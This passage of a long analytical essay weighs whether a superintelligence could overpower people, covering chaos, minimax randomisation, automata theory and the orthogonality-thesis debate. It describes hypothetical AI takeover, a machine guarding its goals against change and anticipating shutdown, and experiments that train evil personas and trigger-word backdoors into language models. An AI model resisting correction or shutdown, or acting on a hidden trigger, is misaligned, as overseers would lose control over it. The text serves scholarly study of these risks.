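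Extra intelligence does little to extend a forecast because errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is off by *e* and the error grows at a rate λ, the error after a time *t* is *e* × exp(λ*t*). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, which happens at *t* = ln(*E*/*e*)/λ. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time to the forecast. If errors double every day, a forecaster whose starting error is a thousandth of *E* gets about ten days. Getting twenty days requires a starting error of a millionth of *E*.

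Measurements cannot keep getting more precise forever, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty. In some systems, atomic-scale uncertainty grows to visible size surprisingly quickly. Heninger and Johnson think this may apply to people too. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this is true of the whole brain. If it is, even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone would respond to what it told them, which would make that person harder to manipulate.

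A reader of their article replied that people don't deal with the weather purely by forecasting it; they also build roofs. An expert pinball player can't predict a ball through twenty bounces, but keeps it where the flippers can control it. By the same reasoning, a planner clever enough to know that chaos defeats any plan relying on a long chain of exact predictions would instead choose plans that work whatever happens. A reader of Hoel's essay made the same point about his question.

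Other readers went further and argued that chaos can help an agent. If tiny causes have large effects, an agent that knows the system precisely enough can steer it with tiny pushes. One of them added that this works only if the agent can keep checking and correcting, and that opponents who are also watching can undo its pushes. If the opponents base their decisions on good random numbers, the agent can't predict what they will do.

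In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use the idea of chaos to argue that intelligence helps more in some jobs than in others. They accept that AI will far outperform people in many fields. They expect its advantage to be largest where someone can judge the finished product, such as a piece of software or a design for a bridge, and smallest in long-range strategy, such as running a company or a country, because so many people affect the outcome that nobody can predict it well.

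Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from the cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. On a scale where the average man scores 5, men who became doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. The executives earned about three times as much as the doctors, 1.93 million kronor a year against 640,000. They argue that if raw information-processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top tenth of a percent, which they do not.

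This evidence is suggestive but not very strong. The heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged only 5.8, so even among company heads, higher scorers tended to run bigger firms. All of these averages lie within one standard deviation of each other, and we can't learn much about a mind far beyond both by comparing a bright person with a slightly brighter one. Barak and Edelman admit that companies might do better with cleverer executives than they now choose, but think it unlikely given how much companies pay them.

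They also think the right comparison is between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI, which is not the contest most people picture. The second firm's only advantage would be in long-range strategy, where they expect intelligence to matter least. AI's achievements since then have mostly been of the kind they predicted, with a product that someone can check. Genewein and colleagues, for example, mention AI converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

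One reader objected that the AI needs only one long-range scheme that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such scheme fails. The reader is right that they can't prove this, but their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that long-range cleverness would usually help less than people expect. Chaos also affects both sides. It reduces the cleverer side's advantage and leaves more to resources and luck, which helps people only while they have more resources.

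### The minimax value

For some games, mathematicians can prove exactly how much intelligence can help. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the *minimax value* is the best result a player can guarantee however clever the opponent is. The opponent can also guarantee that the player gets no more than this. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many strategies has a minimax value if the players may choose their moves at random.

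A game's value is its result when both sides play perfectly. Tic-tac-toe is a draw, and Hoel's lopsided chess game is almost certainly a loss for the machine, which has only a king and pawns. Hoel in effect argues that conquering the world is also a lost position for a lone agent. But a player in a lost position loses only if the opponent plays well enough. A casual player can blunder several times against a king and pawns and still win, but would have less room for error if the machine were missing only a knight.

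Matching pennies is a less obvious case, because any fixed plan loses. Suppose you and a superintelligence each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them together. If the coins match, you pay it a dollar; otherwise, it pays you one. If it knew your choice, it would copy you and win every round.

Now suppose you toss your coin instead of choosing a side. Whatever the superintelligence picks, the coins match half the time, so neither of you gains on average. Knowing your habits and game theory doesn't help it predict a fair toss. The game's minimax value is zero, and you can secure it without any skill.

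The guarantee disappears if you show one side more often than the other. If you show heads with probability *p* and the superintelligence shows heads with probability *q*, your average winnings per round are −(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). When *p* is one half, the first bracket is zero, so *q* makes no difference. When *p* is 0.6, the superintelligence does best by always showing heads. It wins 60 rounds in a hundred and loses 40, so you lose 20 cents a round on average.

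Suppose a museum guard can watch only one of two doors each night. If he tried to guess which one a thief would choose, a brilliant thief would out-guess him. If he picks a door by tossing a coin, the thief's brilliance doesn't help.

But the thief still finds an unwatched door half the time. A minimax strategy guarantees the value of the game, which may be bad. It also protects the guard only if the thief has just two options. A thief who comes in through the roof, or pays the guard to stay at home, is using a move the coin toss doesn't account for. The earlier point about rich domains applies here, and it is the best objection to relying on randomisation for safety. Larger games have minimax values too, but in a conflict between people and a superintelligence nobody could list the moves, let alone work out the right odds for each.

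### How well people randomise

People may be worse than chimpanzees at choosing randomly without a coin to flip. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had mother-and-child pairs of chimpanzees play versions of matching pennies on touch screens. In every round, each animal pressed Left or Right. One, the Matcher, won food if their choices were the same, and the other, the Mismatcher, won food if they differed. The chimpanzees had to learn the payoffs by playing.

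The researchers used three games that differed only in how much the Matcher won on each side. Game theory predicts, oddly, that changing the Matcher's winnings should change only the Mismatcher's behaviour, and that the Matcher should still choose Left half the time and Right half the time. Suppose a match on Left pays the Matcher three times as much as a match on Right. To keep the Matcher from favouring Left, the Mismatcher has to choose Left only a quarter of the time, since three times a quarter equals one times three quarters. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing, which is called an *equilibrium*.

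The theory predicted that Mismatchers would choose Right 50, 75 and 80 percent of the time in the three games, and the chimpanzees chose it 50, 73 and 79 percent of the time. Martin and colleagues also had two groups of people play the third game, one in Japan and one in Bossou, a village in Guinea. On average the people missed the predicted frequencies by about 13 percentage points and the chimpanzees by about 2. The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but the difference remained when the researchers compared only each group's first 400 rounds.

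Martin and colleagues discuss some weaknesses in the comparison. The chimpanzees were relatives playing for food, while the people were strangers. The people in Japan had no financial incentive, but those in Bossou had a strong one and played in much the same way. The researchers think chimpanzees do better because they track an opponent's recent choices more closely, but in testing this they left out the quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which an animal almost always chose the same side of the screen.

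The chimpanzees played only other chimpanzees, so the experiment doesn't show that they would beat people. It suggests that playing close to equilibrium doesn't require high general intelligence, and that people might lose a lot to an opponent that noticed their habits. In ordinary matching pennies, a player who leaned 13 points to one side would lose an average of 26 cents a round to someone who knew it. Playing heads exactly half the time isn't enough to prevent this, because a player who alternates heads and tails does that and is completely predictable.

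People can avoid this by using a coin or a computer that generates random numbers. They have to remember to use it, obey the result even when their instincts disagree, and keep the result secret until they play.

### How much larger a machine has to be

A player who can't flip a coin for every round has to rely on a rule or memorised pattern. Game theorists have worked out how much more complex an opponent must be to exploit such a player. They represent each player as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. A two-state machine for matching pennies might show heads until it loses a round, then tails until it loses again. The number of states measures how complex a strategy the machine can carry out.

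Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that a moderately larger machine has almost no advantage in a long repeated game of pure conflict. If the smaller machine has *n* states, the larger has *Q*(*n*), and ln *Q*(*n*) divided by *n* goes to zero as *n* grows, then the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. Even a machine with *n*¹⁰⁰ states meets this condition. In matching pennies, it would have almost no lasting edge over an opponent with *n* states, once *n* was large enough.

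The proof in the working-paper version (Ben-Porath 1991) depends on the weaker player randomising once, before play begins. In matching pennies, that player can toss a coin *n* times, write down the results and repeat the list forever. At the start of each pass through the list, the larger machine's only memory is its current state. The chance that any given state leads to noticeably better than even results against *n* random tosses shrinks exponentially with *n*. The sum of these chances over all *Q*(*n*) of the machine's states is therefore still close to zero, unless *Q*(*n*) also grows exponentially.

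The result reverses if the larger machine is big enough to hold a counter-strategy for every *n*-state machine it might be facing. It plays the first one until it loses a round, then switches to the next, and eventually reaches one that never loses. Ben-Porath showed that this works when its number of states grows roughly like exp(*cn* ln *n*), where *c* is a constant. The larger machine then does as well as if it saw every move in advance.

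Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that a machine playing matching pennies needs about 2ⁿ states to predict an *n*-state opponent almost perfectly. The larger machine wins almost every round in the long run with 2.001ⁿ states and does very nearly as well with 1.999ⁿ, so the change is gradual. They left open how large its advantage is when its exponential lead is much smaller. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, proved that beating every *n*-state machine in all but finitely many rounds requires about 2ⁿ states, and that 2ⁿ times a polynomial in *n* is enough.

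The theorem's exponential lead is less reassuring for the weaker player when measured in memory instead of states, because a computer with *n* bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ different states. Against a player who repeats a list of 1,000 coin tosses, an opponent needs only about 1,000 bits, roughly the size of a short text message, to record the list the first time and read it back afterwards. A superintelligence could easily do this.

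The theorem also concerns the size of a strategy, not the difficulty of finding a good one, which Ben-Porath deliberately set aside. It is therefore more about memory than about intelligence in general. In practice, you can safely use a random list once, or keep making fresh tosses for as long as you play.

### Limits that bind every mind

No mind, however intelligent, can beat a fair coin. Genewein and colleagues list six broader kinds of limit that apply to any superintelligence.

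| Kind of limit | What it means |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light. Erasing information costs energy, computation has a maximum speed, and a finite space with finite energy holds only so much information. |
| Real time | Experiments on weather, living things, economies and societies take as long as they take, unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them. |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy. Building the possible ones takes time, energy and materials. |
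| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which limits both prediction and control. |
| Complexity | Some problems need impractical amounts of computation in the worst case. |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. |

The limits on real time and on manipulation are the most useful to a weaker side. A plan that needs a new factory or a long biological experiment gives other people time to notice it. Hoel makes the related point that nobody, however smart, could cure cancer without data from experiments. An AI that already had factories and laboratories would be much less constrained, since faster thinking would leave only the physical steps to wait for.

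The limits of logic help the weaker side much less. An attacker can break into one particular computer without a method for predicting what every possible program will do. Computational complexity helps more, since encryption relies on problems that are hard to solve. But Genewein and colleagues point out that the known limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions to ordinary cases can take much less computation. Some of the supposed limits are also assumptions. The same report mentions that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long the hardest problems of a certain kind must take to solve.

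Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from the whole list of limits whether a particular feat is possible. Their examples are "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain, and restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity. The same is true of feats that people would fear. The speed of light stops a message from crossing the Earth in less than about a twenty-fifth of a second, but that doesn't help someone whose power station is under attack. To use a limit as a defence, people would have to show that a specific plan would require breaking it. They can do that for a coin toss because they know everything the opponent is able to do.

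## Whether a superintelligence with simple goals is a contradiction

Some people think humans will never need coin tosses or slow factories to help protect them from a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, because nothing with such a crude goal could be intelligent enough to threaten them.

Bostrom introduced this machine, the paperclip maximizer, in a 2003 paper. It bears nobody any ill will, but people contain iron and occupy useful land, so it turns them into paperclips along with everything else it can reach. Only its goal has to be simple. (Whether great ability requires elaborate machinery is a separate question.)

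Many people who hear the story object that anything so clever would surely notice what a stupid thing this is to want.

### The argument in four steps

No author seems to have set out this objection in full and called the paperclip machine "a contradiction in terms", though several come close. A composite of their arguments would go like this:

1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.
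2. Those domains include reflecting on goals, doubting them and reasoning about ethics.
3. A mind fixed on one simple goal, such as making paperclips, does less of this than a person does.
4. So a mind fixed on one simple goal is not a superintelligence.

Step 1 is Bostrom's definition. Step 2 is hard to deny, since people argue all the time about what is worth wanting, and some are much better at it than others.

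The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though, because the definition requires superiority in only "virtually all" areas. A machine that was hopeless at ethics and far ahead of us at everything else would still qualify. One could insist that reflecting on goals is too important to be the exception, but that is a decision about how to use the word "superintelligence". The other way to defend the conclusion is to show that being bad at reflecting on goals would weaken the machine's other abilities. The forum essay *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* tries this, arguing that a mind unable to question its goal would have a blind spot, with unknown effects on how well it connected ideas about anything else.

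Step 3 has a different problem, which is that it concerns what the machine does, while the definition concerns how well it could do it. Magnus Carlsen may play less chess on holiday than a keen schoolchild, but he is still the better player. Likewise, a paperclip machine might spend no time wondering whether paperclips matter and still be able to write the best book on the subject if doing so would get it more paperclips.

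### The orthogonality thesis

The main case against the argument is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* as a means to something else, the way most people want money. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind.

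The thesis is plausible because the same skill can serve many ends. Suppose a machine knew enough about mosquitoes, money and governments to work out which actions would prevent the most cases of malaria. It could presumably use the same abilities to work out which actions would produce the most paperclips. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence could not have the goal of making paperclips has to explain why the machine would lose those abilities once it acted on its answer.

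"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent agent might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips.

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, no discovery about ethics could by itself change what a machine wanted. This would support Bostrom's argument, but Bostrom says his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do move people by themselves, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

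He also considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence.

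*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis cautiously, as the claim that an AI's great capability doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This doesn't imply that paperclip machines are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for showing that hostile AI is possible and then proceeding as if they had shown it was probable. That may be a fair criticism of forecasts, but the contradiction argument is that a paperclip machine is impossible, so showing that one is possible is enough to refute it.

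### An expert on ethics who does nothing about it

Suppose Ruth is the world's leading expert on what well-off people owe to the poor. She can explain what is wrong with every argument against giving away a tenth of one's income. Governments consult her on their hardest cases, and several of her students have given away a good deal of money after reading her books. Ruth herself gives nothing, and when asked about it, she agrees that she is doing wrong but doesn't change her behavior.

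Ruth's gardener has never read any philosophy and gives half his wages to a children's hospital. He is probably the better person, but he couldn't do her job. If you needed someone to find the flaw in a moral argument, you would ask Ruth.

Ruth has also done everything in step 2. She has reflected on her goals, doubted them and reasoned about them more carefully than anyone else alive, and she still wants to go sailing. Someone can reason well about their goals without being moved by the reasoning. Step 3 treats the machine's failure to be moved as a lack of ability, but it need not be one.

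Philosophers who doubt that Ruth is possible usually hold *motivational internalism*. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines this as the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings at least a minimal motivation to act on it. On this view, either Ruth feels a slight pull toward giving, which her desire to sail outweighs, or she doesn't sincerely believe what she says and is only an expert on what follows from other people's moral beliefs. But she can still advise governments, win arguments and predict what conscientious people will do, which are the abilities that would matter in a conflict.

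But Ruth is human, and she may have learned ethics by caring about it when she was young. Perhaps nobody can become an expert in ethics without caring about it at some point, in which case a machine that never cared would be worse at ethics than we are. It could still be far better than us at everything else, and the word "virtually" would again let it count as a superintelligence.

### Two meanings of intelligence

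*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) makes a more careful argument, that the standard case for thinking AI could wipe out humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the two premises together don't support the conclusion.

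Müller and Cannon argue that people imagine *general intelligence*, which is like ours but greater, in the premise about losing control, but mean *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal, in the premise about goals. They then try using one meaning throughout.

If both premises are about general intelligence, the argument has a problem, because people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of time and stop. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same. Anyone who denies that it would change its goals has to say that it couldn't or wouldn't reflect on them, that it would reflect on them but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the result. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, so Müller and Cannon think the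 denial needs substantial new arguments.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. Müller and Cannon grant that a merely instrumental superintelligence is possible, and say that programs such as AlphaGo are already superintelligent in that sense. But AlphaGo has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off.

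They imagine a vastly improved program, AlphaGo+++, and list the thoughts that people who fear AI expect it to have, such as that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They also list thoughts it supposedly never has, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why a program that can work out that it should rob a bank would not go on to notice that its goal might not be worth pursuing.

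Their own illustration suggests an answer. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to the general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. That takes a much wider view than the soldier's, but the general never has to ask whether the war is worth winning. An agent can therefore be very flexible about everything else while its final goal stays fixed, and a dangerous machine would need this kind of flexibility.

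### Why a paperclip machine might keep its goal

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any part of it that doesn't serve some goal. He accepts that a superintelligence must be able to reason about ethics far better than we can, but he thinks "accessible" has two meanings in the argument about AlphaGo+++. A thought may be accessible in the sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the sense that the machine can also conclude that it is true.

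A superintelligence can consider everything that people can. But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to reach some conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not always better than breaking it, other things being equal, and AlphaGo+++ would be right to reject the claim that it is.

One might object that "better" means something else, but Häggström answers that the machine would then have no reason to care. Suppose "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments". The machine can agree that killing everybody would break a commandment billions of times and still do it, because it wants to win at Go.

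He also describes what would happen if the paperclip machine reflected on its goal. Suppose something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer of them, so it doesn't switch. Bostrom calls this tendency *goal-content integrity* and argues that most agents would have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals.

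A paperclip machine could change its goal under the right conditions. Häggström imagines a stronger AI capturing it and making an offer. If the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, containing 10¹⁷ paperclips. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The machine works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

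The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal all along would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximize them. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal like maximizing paperclips, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

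### If there are moral facts

The circularity matters if there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone wants. Häggström calls the conditions that would defeat his reasoning the "Moral Realism Tall Order": an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that discovers it will act on it. If all three hold, the paperclip machine would give up paperclips. Philosophers dispute each condition, and Häggström doubts that all three hold.

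Ruth fails only the last condition. She has discovered what she ought to do but does something else. *Against Coercion* (2026), which is more hopeful about moral facts, says that if they are real there is "a decent chance" that people and AI would come to agree about them. It also points out that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones.

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could survive even if fully understanding a moral fact always moved people to act on it, because a machine might be a perfect planner and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. But the machine would then be worse than some people in one domain. A defender of the contradiction argument could fairly say that step 3 is then true, and that only the word "virtually" prevents the conclusion.

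### Machines that misread their instructions

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, comes closest to calling such machines self-contradictory. He calls a whole class of AI disaster stories "logically incoherent". In the title's story, designers tell an AI to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore finds it odd to suppose that a machine could be too clever for anyone to stop and still think that kindness means doing something violently against people's will. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky, who imagined an AI that learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and then filled the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard asked how an AI that could control the galaxy would fail to tell a smiley face from a human one.

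Loosemore finds the contradiction in what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its information is incomplete, its concepts are vague and it has to cut its calculations short. Yet in the stories, when the programmers tell it that the drip is obviously a mistake, it carries on as if its conclusions could not be wrong. Loosemore thinks such a machine would notice the inconsistency and redesign itself.

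Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version that he posted on a web forum, adds that if the machine ignores overwhelming evidence of a mistake this time, it has probably done so many times before, so it is hard to see how it became superintelligent.

Readers replied that the machine hasn't made a mistake. If the programmers' code defines benevolence in a way that doesn't match what they meant, the machine might understand what they meant and still pursue the goal as coded, because that is its goal. One reader accused Loosemore of switching between benevolence as the code defines it and benevolence as people understand it. Loosemore answered that the gap between the two was the whole subject of his paper, and that these readers were repeating the position he had refuted.

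Loosemore is right about a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers meant. Their protests are strong evidence that it has misunderstood them, and ignoring that evidence would be stupid by its own standard. But a machine whose goal is simply to make paperclips isn't trying to do what its programmers meant, so it can admit that its reasoning is fallible, double-check its calculations, and keep making paperclips.

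It also now seems less likely that a superintelligence would misread its instructions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can't simply assume it would have a primitive grasp of morality or human instructions, since today's language models already understand both fairly well. But this is evidence that capable machines understand what we want, and the paperclip machine could understand what we want and still not care about it.

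### Goals too complicated to write down

The goal of making paperclips is more complicated than it looks. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples would count, or C-clamps, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they would snap at once. Petersen also asks whether a paperclip would count if nobody could ever use it, because the machine had turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

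This raises a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its final goal for a reason, the reason must depend on some further standard, and that standard was its real goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what they really want. We think Scrooge has improved, for example, when he comes to prefer good company to money.

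Petersen responds that the standard can be *coherence*, meaning that an agent tries to make all its beliefs and desires fit together without treating any of them as beyond question. He then tries to argue from coherence to ethics.

A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who gave Parfit's Tuesday preference to a woman called Hortense. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified and cancel when Tuesday comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there.

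Software can copy itself, so a machine may find no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that shares its goals. Petersen argues that if the machine expects its successors to carry on its goals, it should see that it was likewise meant to carry on the goals of its predecessors, including the people who designed it. Those people's goals are bound up with everyone else's. Petersen suggests that ethical reasoning is more or less the process of fitting all these goals together as well as possible, and that a superintelligence would be extremely good at it.

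The weakest step is from understanding one's predecessors to adopting their goals. A woman may know exactly why her grandfather founded the family brewery and still sell it. Petersen himself mentions an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought one could imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula who aimed to cause as much suffering as possible.

Hortense is also an awkward example for anyone arguing that simple goals make a mind less able, because her problem is that what she wants keeps changing. A machine that always wants paperclips doesn't have that problem, and is in that respect more coherent than most people.

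Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He admits that his argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough to write down. If someone specified a paperclip exactly, including its alloy and range of sizes, and this goal were enough to get a superintelligence started, he says "we would still be in serious trouble". His argument therefore offers the least reassurance about superintelligences with simple goals, the kind that the contradiction argument is about.

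### Whether one goal would make a mind less able

In the talk he published on Idle Words, Cegłowski says that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that this "may be part of what it even means to be intelligent". He expects that a real paperclip maximizer would spend its time writing poems about paperclips. He mentions a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that asks its purpose, learns that it is to pass the butter, and stares at its hands in despair. But elsewhere in the talk he says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who did nothing but smoke cannabis and play World of Warcraft.

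Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that complex motives might be necessary, because an agent that judged every possible plan by its effect on a single goal would have too many plans to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves a turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The world outside chess has far more possibilities. The problem of working out what is relevant without examining everything is known as the *frame problem*.

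Heylighen argues that living things avoid the problem by having many values at once, such as hunger, fear and affection, which direct their attention to what matters. A deer that hears a twig crack at a water hole runs without calculating anything. He argues that language models avoid it because they absorbed human values along with knowledge from their training text. If you asked one to design an efficient paperclip factory, he says, it would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models, and that forcing one to pursue a single goal would make it less creative and less intelligent, even at achieving that goal.

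This is the best attempt to show that the weakness would spread, and it does rule out a machine that examines every possible plan, but nobody needs to build one. Stockfish has a single goal, and instead of examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, it discards most moves early and makes quick estimates of the rest. Heylighen accepts that such shortcuts work within one field but doubts that they carry over to others. Perhaps a machine would need something like curiosity and caution to cope with the wider world, but it could have those traits as a means of making paperclips.

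Researchers can test a small part of this by training bad aims into a capable model and measuring what happens to its abilities. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They trained some copies further on ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, answered in the voice of an evil character, and other copies on incorrect answers. Another AI model scored each copy's replies for *misalignment*, defined as a clear intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or plainly unethical acts.

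The copies with the evil character scored much higher for misalignment than the ones trained on incorrect answers, which showed almost none. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of academic subjects, the copies trained on incorrect answers did worse than the original models, but the evil copies did almost exactly as well, so learning a bad character did not reduce ability in these models. Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 malicious answers to questions with a trigger word or phrase attached and 500 harmless answers to questions without one. These models behaved normally until the trigger appeared.

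*Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026) includes a similar check on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Training on wrong claims about Brexit or Germany's Cannabis Act made the model misaligned but left its MMLU score within about one point of the original's. Its instruction-following score fell further, to between five and eight points below that of a copy trained on true claims. On a test of willingness to help with harmful requests, the Brexit model was the worst of the three versions trained on that topic, while the cannabis model was the best of its three.

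These results count against the idea that bad aims always damage a mind, but they show very little about far stronger minds. The models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and MMLU tests knowledge, not the ability to run a mining company. An evil character also differs from a simple goal. A model that imitates one can draw on the many villains in fiction, and so on a rich set of human motives, as Heylighen would expect. Nobody in these experiments gave a model a single lasting goal, or enough time and ability to reflect on it and perhaps abandon it.

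### If intelligence includes wisdom

If intelligence included wisdom, meaning good judgment about what is worth doing, the contradiction argument would succeed. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts that the orthogonality thesis would then be false, but argues that the two are separate because intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and wisdom is the ability to judge whether that goal is worth pursuing.

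Someone who argues that a superintelligence would be safe because it would be wise can't then cite a system's results in mathematics and engineering as proof that it is a superintelligence. They would also have to test its judgment, and *Architectural Wisdom* acknowledges that wisdom is much harder to measure.

The argument does not rule out a machine that has every ability except wisdom. Such a machine could predict, design and persuade far better than any person and still want only to make paperclips. What Yudkowsky says about a superintelligence foreseeing your plan to cut its power applies equally to this machine. Bostrom uses the narrow meaning of intelligence because he wants to predict what such systems would do. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, although they would not call it a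 general superintelligence.

A superintelligence that was wise might not be safe for people either. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about what would follow if the true morality were simply to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on it would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be that. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would convert almost the whole accessible universe and leave us the Milky Way. Anyone who rejected the offer would have a conflict of aims with a mind that was both cleverer and, on this assumption, morally right.­

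## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Calling one mind more intelligent than another assumes that intelligence comes in amounts, as height does. People who expect humans to lose to a vastly more intelligent agent assume this, and so do people who think such an agent would have to be wise. Some critics disagree because they think minds differ in too many ways to be ranked. On their view, calling an agent "vastly more intelligent" makes no more sense than calling a hammer "vastly better" than a saw.

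### Many kinds of thinking

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, brought this argument to a wide audience in 2017 with The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He says people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity like loudness, with a small animal at the low end, a genius higher up and a machine off the chart. He argues that nobody can rank eight animals, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale, from least to most intelligent, because zoologists have many measures for different kinds of thinking but none that covers them all.

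Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because different minds are good at different things. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns. This probably overstates squirrels' memory, since they also find nuts by smell and lose many of them, but few people could find even a hundred buried nuts after a winter. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Kelly also points out that after 200 years of industry, machines can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine does every physical task better than an average person. He expects the same of artificial minds.

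The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the argument more precise. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg's definition. There are an enormous number of goals and environments, and an agent can do well with some combinations and very badly with others. To reduce this to one number, you would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts, score the agent on each and combine the scores. They argue that each step is arbitrary, and that for any plausible formula, which they call Model X, there will be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

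### How the weights decide the order

Suppose Nora and Piet get marks out of ten in three domains.

| | Mathematics | Persuasion | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Piet | 5 | 6 | 7 |

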